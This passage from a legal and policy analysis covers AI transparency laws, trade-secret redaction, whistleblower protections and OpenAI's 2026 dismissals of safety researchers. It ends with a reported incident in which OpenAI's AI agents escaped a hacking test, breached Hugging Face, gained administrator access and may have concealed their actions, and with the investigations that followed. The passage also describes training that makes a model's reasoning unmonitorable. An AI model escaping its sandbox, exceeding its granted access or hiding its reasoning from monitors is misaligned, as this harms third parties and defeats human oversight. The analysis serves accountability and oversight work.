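Hattingh's first proposal would bar a developer from withholding information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. In the virus example, nobody can interpret the score without some idea of how the test worked, so the developer would probably have to publish at least part of the method. But the developer could still argue that publication would endanger public safety, which is another permitted ground for redaction. That might be true, since a realistic test of whether a model can help someone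 grow a virus may contain instructions for growing one.

The other change is review by the attorney general. The developer would submit every redaction with its justification, and the attorney general could reject one after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the information. The developer would then release a corrected version. In the example, the attorney general's staff would read the whole procedure. They might find that only one shortcut in it has commercial value, and that the developer can safely publish the number of tasks, how human experts did on them and how often the graders disagreed. Those details would give the public enough information to judge the score.

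Each change does much less without the other. If the attorney general could review redactions but the law had no public-interest limit, the state would see the procedure, but the developer could still withhold it from the public because the method really is a trade secret. With only the limit, the developer would judge its own redactions. Hattingh still considers the limit more important, because a law that always protects trade secrets could strengthen a company's takings claim against a later, stricter law.

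Both ideas have precedents in existing law. Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals can make companies justify their trade-secret claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge. Another California statute already denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data. Claims about AI may be harder to review, though, because an attorney general's office probably has few people who can tell an efficient testing method from an inadequate one. Hattingh allows for an independent administrative body to do the reviews instead.

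### The developers' case for redaction

Anything a developer publishes for researchers is also available to its rivals. If it pays for a better safety test and must then share it with every competitor, it has less reason to pay for the next one. The public might still be better off, since it benefits when every developer uses the better test. Publication can also spoil a test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief steal them.

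Some of the secrets belong to other companies. Martinez notes that developers license data and other material under non-disclosure agreements, while SB 53 mentions only "the frontier developer's" trade secrets. A developer may therefore break its contract by publishing a partner's secret, or break the law by redacting too much. It could argue that other laws require it to protect the partner, but Martinez thinks it is unclear how much redaction that would justify. Martinez advises companies to write new contracts that expressly permit the disclosures SB 53 calls for, which would mostly fix the problem.

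The practical burden seems light so far. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53. But it also quoted Jessica Ji of CSET, who said the covered companies were "basically already doing these things".

These are good reasons to keep the virus test from competitors and attackers, but much weaker reasons to keep it from an official bound to secrecy. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes confidential disclosure to regulators as a way to protect trade secrets and still allow meaningful oversight. A developer could reply, as Villasenor does about government databases, that the regulator's copy will attract hackers. In that case, the official could read the file at the company's office instead.

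### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315, which made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. Both laws use California's thresholds for computing and revenue. The European Union's AI Act relies much more on inspection. The four laws would treat the blacked-out virus test differently:

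| | **Who outside the company can read the hidden procedure** | **When the rules apply** | **Maximum penalty** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Nobody, unless the attorney general obtains it in a lawsuit | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Nobody, unless the attorney general obtains it in a lawsuit or the regulator writes a new rule | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
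| **Illinois, SB 315** | An auditor whom the developer hires | Registration from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **European Union, AI Act** | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Hattingh's article describes a stronger New York bill than the one that will take effect, a draft that let the attorney general and a state security agency request the unredacted document. The amendment repealed that text, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, developers must justify their redactions and keep the originals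 for five years. New York also dropped a rule against releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised in the earlier bill.

The final act is stricter than SB 53 in smaller ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and developers need its agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. As in California, those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff "authorized to know" the information may read them.

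The same office can write rules, which may be New York's most important addition. It may consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. Because the redaction clause covers only documents that developers publish, the office could try to demand the full text. The state might then receive information that only the company can read now, and the legislature would not need to vote again. Developers would probably object that the legislature had just removed a similar power from the act.

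Illinois requires disclosure to an independent auditor as well as to the public and the state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire such an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and make no notes or copies.

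The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including the redaction rule. An auditor who reads the virus test and thinks the redaction was unnecessary can report a violation. Commenting on an earlier Illinois bill with a similar audit, Hattingh doubted that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade-secret claims. The auditors' main job is to check whether the developer follows its own framework, and the developer chooses them.

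The developer also redacts the audit report before anyone else reads it. It publishes the redacted version with a short summary and sends the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either office asks for access to the report, the act grants it "with redactions". Yet the act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, but they did not explain how. Unlike the inspector general who audited the FBI, an Illinois auditor reports to the company it examines and may have no notes to support a disputed finding.

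### The European Commission's right to inspect

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models, it can test the model. Under *Article 92*, it can also appoint independent experts and request source code.

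In the virus example, an official who reads the hidden procedure still depends on the developer's record of the score, unless the official also has the model and can repeat the test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets out how far this access extends. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must commit to security protocols. The developer may object to the Commission's choice of expert but, unlike in Illinois, does not choose the expert itself.

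The Commission normally keeps what it learns confidential. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, request only strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it. The duty has exceptions, and Margoni and King (2026) emphasize that European trade-secret law allows some disclosures in the public interest. They describe a tiered system in which a narrow audience receives sensitive information and the public gets what it needs to hold developers accountable, such as a summary of a model's training content.

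The July regulation also contains a procedure close to the one Hattingh wanted. Once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine, it can tell a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and describe each redaction. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim or decide that an overriding interest requires disclosure. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission can set a date for disclosure in a reasoned decision. This procedure mainly governs who may see the case file, so it doesn't let a researcher challenge a redaction in a document on a developer's website. But it shows that a regulator can have both a duty of confidentiality and a way to test claims of secrecy.

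The EU's fines give developers a stronger reason to cooperate than the American ones do. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. However, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is short of the skilled staff it needs to make much use of a right to inspect model weights. Writing in May, Christoph described the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer, and cited a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

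Europeans also have to take the Commission's word for what it finds, much as Americans had to take Senator Wyden's. But Wyden could only warn people that something was wrong. If the Commission finds a serious risk in the redacted material, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, all without publishing the test.

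## Employees who know the secret and OpenAI's dismissals of 2026

Even an inspector who can demand any document has to know which one to demand. Employees often know, because they ran the test or sat in the meeting where somebody explained the result away. A developer can also keep them quiet more easily than anyone else, since it pays them and has usually made them promise confidentiality. OpenAI has twice had to defend how it used this power over employees, in 2024 over the agreements it gave departing staff and in 2026 over its dismissal of three safety researchers.

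### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who signed therefore could not warn colleagues who would later face the same choice.

OpenAI enforced the promise through equity. It paid employees partly in units that vested over time and gave them a share of its future profits. Employees normally own vested units outright, but under the exit papers, someone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose them. The company could also exclude people from the occasional sales where staff could cash out their units, a serious threat since the units weren't traded on a stock exchange. Because OpenAI controlled the equity, it could penalize people without first suing and winning, which a company relying on an ordinary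 non-disclosure agreement would have to do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of the Vox report. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on corporate documents that gave the company the power to take it back. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

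The duty of confidentiality remained, so Kokotajlo could now call OpenAI reckless but could not necessarily describe an unpublished test result that had led him to that view. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wanted companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed. As Sayidali and colleagues note, ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks they feared were not illegal.

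### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI had also begun to dismiss safety staff over how they handled information. In spring 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers* noted it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent a safety planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive.

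A similar dispute began on October 1, 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator examining a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

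OpenAI explained the firings in slightly more detail over the following week but never gave specifics. It first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its later statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

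The researchers gave three different accounts:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him aloud, with nothing in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody specified what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
- **Balesni** said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.
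- **Wang** said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a product. They denied giving a journalist information about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and wrote that the resulting article had damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such models. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

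OpenAI agreed with the recommendations. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### What remains undisclosed

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules "as they then stood". Someone can make every effort to follow a rule and still break it, particularly if the rule is unsettled. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material on the proposed agreement between companies, and that board members and senior executives knew of this work. He and OpenAI may have disagreed about which details were sensitive. Wang says the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish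 them, and that she opened one by accident and reported it within minutes. If so, the company's IT department deserves much of the blame.

None of this can be checked from outside, because OpenAI has not disclosed the facts that would settle it. In the reports of October 9, the missing information included:

- what each of the three shared or read, and which policy that violated;
- who received the information, and whether they were entitled to it;
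- who carried out the investigation, and what evidence they found;
- whether the three had anything to do with a memo to the board, the subject of a rumor inside OpenAI that they say nobody ever raised with them.

METR declined to comment, and the three did not respond to NPR's requests for interviews.

OpenAI may have decent reasons for its silence, since a detailed accusation could repeat the secret, invade an employee's privacy or lead to a defamation suit. But the company is asking outsiders to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence, as its board did in 2023, and this time the conclusion is about people whose job was to find fault with its models.

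Such cases are hard to judge even with more detail. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will decide for themselves why it happened.

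### Who may lawfully be told

An American AI employee who wants to disclose a company secret has to work out which of several laws applies, because each protects disclosures of different information to different recipients.

**Trade-secret immunity.** Since 2016, federal law has protected some people who disclose a trade secret from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018) covers disclosures made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers court filings made under seal, and someone who sues over retaliation can use the secret in that case on similar terms. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, an employer that fails to do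 so can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee. The rule covers contractors too, but it does not excuse breaking into files.

This immunity does not mention claims for breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer sue an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because the employee had not yet established that his purpose qualified for immunity. Most importantly for AI safety, the immunity does not cover reporting a danger that breaks no law.

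A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up SEC whistleblower rewards.

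In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had made a similar complaint to the SEC about OpenAI, alleging that its agreements made staff give up such rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The rule would help an engineer who knew her company had lied to investors about a safety test, but she would have little to report to the SEC if the company had told investors nothing.

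**SB 53.** California's law on catastrophic AI risk has its own labor provisions, which the previous two rules lack any equivalent of, because they protect some warnings about lawful conduct. The California Legislature barred frontier developers from using a policy or contract to prevent certain disclosures, and from retaliating against employees who make them. Three conditions apply:

1. The person must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
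2. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.
3. She must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for their risks does not meet the first condition. She still has every California employee's right to report a violation of law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify. The list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' own incident reports. An employee who warned it about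 a danger that broke no law would therefore not be using the protected route.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They must not share a report with any officer or director it accuses. If Ilya Sutskever's concern in 2023 had been about catastrophic risk, such a channel would have given him a more formal way to reach OpenAI's directors than a disappearing email.

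### A federal bill that has not passed

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect far more people than SB 53. Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with senators from both parties. It would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law forbids the practice. SB 53 protects a warning about lawful conduct only if the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe.

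Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker could report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and twice her lost pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee in charge to support the bill, and cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason it is needed.

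The bill was still in that committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass the defense bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent.

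### Four disclosures tested against the rules

Suppose a safety researcher in California learns that her company has found a cheaper way to train models. As a side effect, a model's written reasoning no longer shows what the model is doing, so people monitoring the reasoning can't notice a dangerous plan. The method is a valuable trade secret, and no law requires a developer to keep its models' reasoning readable.

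The practice would violate SB 53 if the company had promised in its published safety framework to monitor that reasoning, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. That case is listed separately in the table.

| **Disclosure** | **Trade-secret immunity** | **Securities rule** | **SB 53 and general California law** | **Federal bill, if enacted** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
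| **A legal violation, told to a regulator** | Yes, if she reports it in confidence and for that purpose only | Only a possible securities violation, told to the SEC | Yes, for employees generally | Yes, for a violation of federal law |
| **A lawful but dangerous practice, told to a regulator** | No | No | Only if she is a covered employee, the danger is catastrophic, and she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, if she tells a federal authority and the danger is substantial and specific |
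| **The same practice, told to an outside reviewer** | No | No | No | Probably not |
| **The same practice, told to a journalist** | No | No | No | Probably not |

The second row is the most uncertain. A model that people can't monitor makes many accidents more likely but may not pose a risk of any particular one, so a judge could decide that the danger is not "specific". The researcher would have to guess the judge's ruling before she called.

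The commitments a developer makes in its public framework also affect how much protection its employees have. An employee who sees the company break a clear commitment to monitor models can report a violation, but if the framework is vague, she has to argue about how great the danger is.

The law treats an outside reviewer much like a journalist, even though a reviewer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can test the claim and keep the training method from competitors, while a journalist may publish it. There are partial ways around this. A government testing body would probably count as a federal authority under SB 53. The trade-secret immunity also covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", so a researcher might be able to report a suspected violation through a reviewer who passes it on. Otherwise she needs her company's permission to share the secret with a reviewer.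 Korbak apparently had permission to talk to METR, but if his account is right, he lost his job over how he used that permission.

An employee who told a journalist the secret would risk dismissal and a lawsuit, but probably not prison. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, and a person who wants to warn the public usually doesn't intend that.

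### The route for intelligence employees

A CIA analyst who told a journalist about a dangerous classified program could well go to prison, but she has a better official way to raise her concern than the AI researcher does. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, she can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days after receiving the complaint to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it does not, the analyst may approach the committees herself, but she must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

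The analyst can report an urgent concern even if no law was broken, because the term covers serious or flagrant problems in an intelligence activity as well as violations of law. It does not cover mere disagreements about policy. Everyone who handles her report is already allowed to read the secret, so she can report it without breaking a promise of confidentiality. An AI researcher has nobody comparable outside the company whose regular job is to receive its secrets.

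The route depends heavily on officials who may be the subject of the complaint or owe their jobs to that person. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. The committees received it only after its existence became public. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

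Protection against retaliation is also weak. The 1998 law did not forbid it. President Obama banned it in a 2012 directive and Congress followed in 2014, but employees who face it generally have to ask inspectors general for help and cannot sue. Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official, took his concerns about a surveillance program to congressional staff and helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate it. He later talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped all ten charges a year later in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor.

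An AI company that wanted to borrow from this system should focus more on who receives complaints than on the procedure for making them. Staff need to know in advance of someone outside management who may hear the whole secret, and managers should not be able to hold the complaint back.

### Trust as a condition of access

OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust". A company shares a dangerous test result with its safety staff only because it expects them not to pass it on. If each of them could decide privately which outsiders should see it, managers would tell fewer people, and the safety team would probably be among the first to lose access. Trade secret law also encourages companies to guard information, since it remains a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Outside evaluators depend on this trust too,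 because a developer that fears leaks will show them less.

All of that justifies having rules about information and dismissing people who seriously break them, but not leaving the rules unclear or the reasons unstated. Korbak and colleagues say that staff can no longer tell what is allowed, and a researcher who can't tell will avoid all outsiders, including those the company has invited in.

The government has more dangerous secrets than OpenAI, but it usually explains itself better to the people it stops trusting. Under a 1995 executive order, an official who loses a security clearance must receive a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. The official can reply in writing and appeal to a panel. An agency's head can skip a step by personally certifying that following it would harm national security, and courts rarely second-guess the outcome, so the process doesn't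 guarantee fairness. By contrast, Korbak says that OpenAI had a conversation with him and a security guard took his badge.

OpenAI could answer the charge of retaliation without publishing anything. It could tell each of the three dismissed employees in writing exactly what they are accused of, and let the Safety and Security Committee, or a reviewer acceptable to both sides, read the investigation file. The committee or reviewer would report only whether the evidence supported the dismissals and whether the company had treated similar conduct by others the same way. If the committee did this, outsiders would still have to trust a body that belongs to OpenAI's foundation, but would no longer depend on the managers who made the decision.

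### Promises and statutes

A developer can give its employees substantial protections by contract. It can waive any ban on criticism, as OpenAI did in 2024, and guarantee that employees keep their vested equity if a dispute arises. It can name an outside reviewer and promise not to sue or discipline anyone who confidentially raises a concern about risk with that reviewer. It can also agree in advance to pay a fixed sum if an arbitrator finds that it retaliated. A signed promise protects employees better than a policy on the company's internal website, because managers can rewrite a policy shortly before a dispute.

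But a company can waive only its own rights. If a test file contains data that a partner supplied in confidence, the partner may still sue the employee who shared it. No employer can grant immunity from prosecution or require a public official to investigate an employee's report. Remedies are also harder to promise. Courts seldom order a company that broke an employment contract to take the employee back, whereas the federal bill would provide for reinstatement. Under SB 53, a judge can issue a temporary order against retaliation while a case is pending, must consider whether the company's conduct will frighten other employees, and does not have to suspend the order while the company appeals.

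A statute can also shift the burden of proof. Nothing public establishes that Balesni warned an executive about a catastrophic danger, or that such a warning contributed to his dismissal. If he could show both, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The company would then have to show a judge the investigation that it has so far only described, and his lawyers could demand the rest in discovery. If his contract requires private arbitration, the public might never see any of it. The federal bill would bar employers from imposing such clauses before a dispute arises.

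## The Hugging Face incident, an invited investigation and a state lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own, and OpenAI learned only some days later that its test was the cause.

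Most of the evidence about the agents was on OpenAI's computers, so outsiders could not work out by themselves why the attack had happened or whether it might happen again. OpenAI let in three outside investigators on agreed terms. California's attorney general later tried to compel answers, first with subpoenas and then with a lawsuit. So far, the invited investigators seem to have seen far more of the raw evidence than the state has, though the state has asked harder questions.

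### The terms of the invitation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and the terms on which OpenAI gave them access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an outside evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and that evening began a visit to its offices that was planned to last two days. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and published their report on August 26.

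OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from June 26 to July 13. They could answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, but checking that claim was also outside the investigation's scope.

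The agreement excluded most other topics. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behavior arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also did not assess OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI published a separate report the same day, promising better isolation and monitoring. The investigators had not seen that report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

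OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well.

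METR took no fee, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They needed the models because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators spot-checked the results where they could. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They worried more that its summaries were too charitable to the agents.

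OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

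### What the redaction summary statement tells a reader

The investigators open the report with a sentence they call a redaction summary statement. They write that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

The sentence is informative because the investigators could have left it out. If OpenAI had removed a fact that changed their conclusions and refused any wording that would alert readers to the gap, the investigators would have had to keep the fact secret, but they could not honestly have printed the sentence. A reader who knew to look for it would have found it missing or changed, and would have learned that OpenAI was hiding something important, though not what. Senator Wyden's warning about the Patriot Act gave the public about as much information, but he had to improvise it, whereas the investigators had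 agreed in advance that they could disclose their terms.

A reader can therefore infer that the important redactions are marked, provided the investigators are honest. SB 53 offers less assurance, because a company that redacts its own safety report under that law also decides how to describe what it removed. In this case, three people from two other organizations had read the original and would have risked their reputations by signing a false statement.

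The sentence doesn't rule out unmarked redactions that the investigators considered unimportant. It also covers only their own conclusions, which answer only the seven questions. For example, OpenAI removed context about how it trained the main model, which would matter a lot to someone asking why the model behaved as it did. But the agreement had already excluded how the behavior arose in training. A company that can set the scope of an investigation has less need to redact. A statement about redactions also can't cover evidence that the investigators never received.

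### Whether the terms were too restrictive

An investigation is open to objection when the company being investigated picks the dates, agrees to the questions and edits the answers. The three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had asked it to keep a promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. That access would have gone further, since an employee can often look for a document without knowing in advance that it exists.

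METR replies that OpenAI did not have to let anyone in and that it gave more when asked, and the record supports this. On the first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset, and OpenAI invited them back. Their second report still noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. It also gave them a tenfold higher limit on how fast they could run its models.

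To check whether anything large was missing, they then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of the worst-behaved agents, many messages would have had no matching transcript. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could in theory have removed matching items from each, but that would have been much harder than leaving out some transcripts. Few outside reviewers of a company can test whether their evidence is complete.

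This answers most of the objection about data but not the one about scope, because extra transcripts from the same eighteen days contain no information about incidents in May or about who ignored an alarm.

Another problem is that METR depends on being invited again. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims, but they also made changes to emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

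Publishing this was unusually honest, and the admission helps readers more than a claim of complete independence would have. The numbers are probably reliable, since the investigators explain how they got them. Their favorable judgments deserve more caution, including the praise for OpenAI as "very forthcoming" and the description of the exercise as an excellent precedent. METR has to wonder whether it will be given access next time, a concern the FBI's auditors didn't have when they counted errors in 29 applications. A policy against taking fees won't remove that concern, because METR needs access more than it needs money.

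### What California demanded

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, two days before the METR report came out. The Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states that asserted OpenAI could not or would not make its products safe. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions autumn reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

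California has gone furthest by demanding information from OpenAI in a formal investigation, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September. An investigative subpoena lets an attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit, but only a judge can force a company to comply.

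On November 16 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public. The state relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while it broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping.

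Much of the lawsuit concerns topics that the invited investigators had agreed to leave alone:

| Outside the METR and Redwood investigation | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| Whether similar incidents had happened | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| Whether the safeguards worked | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight |
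| Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13 | Agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems |
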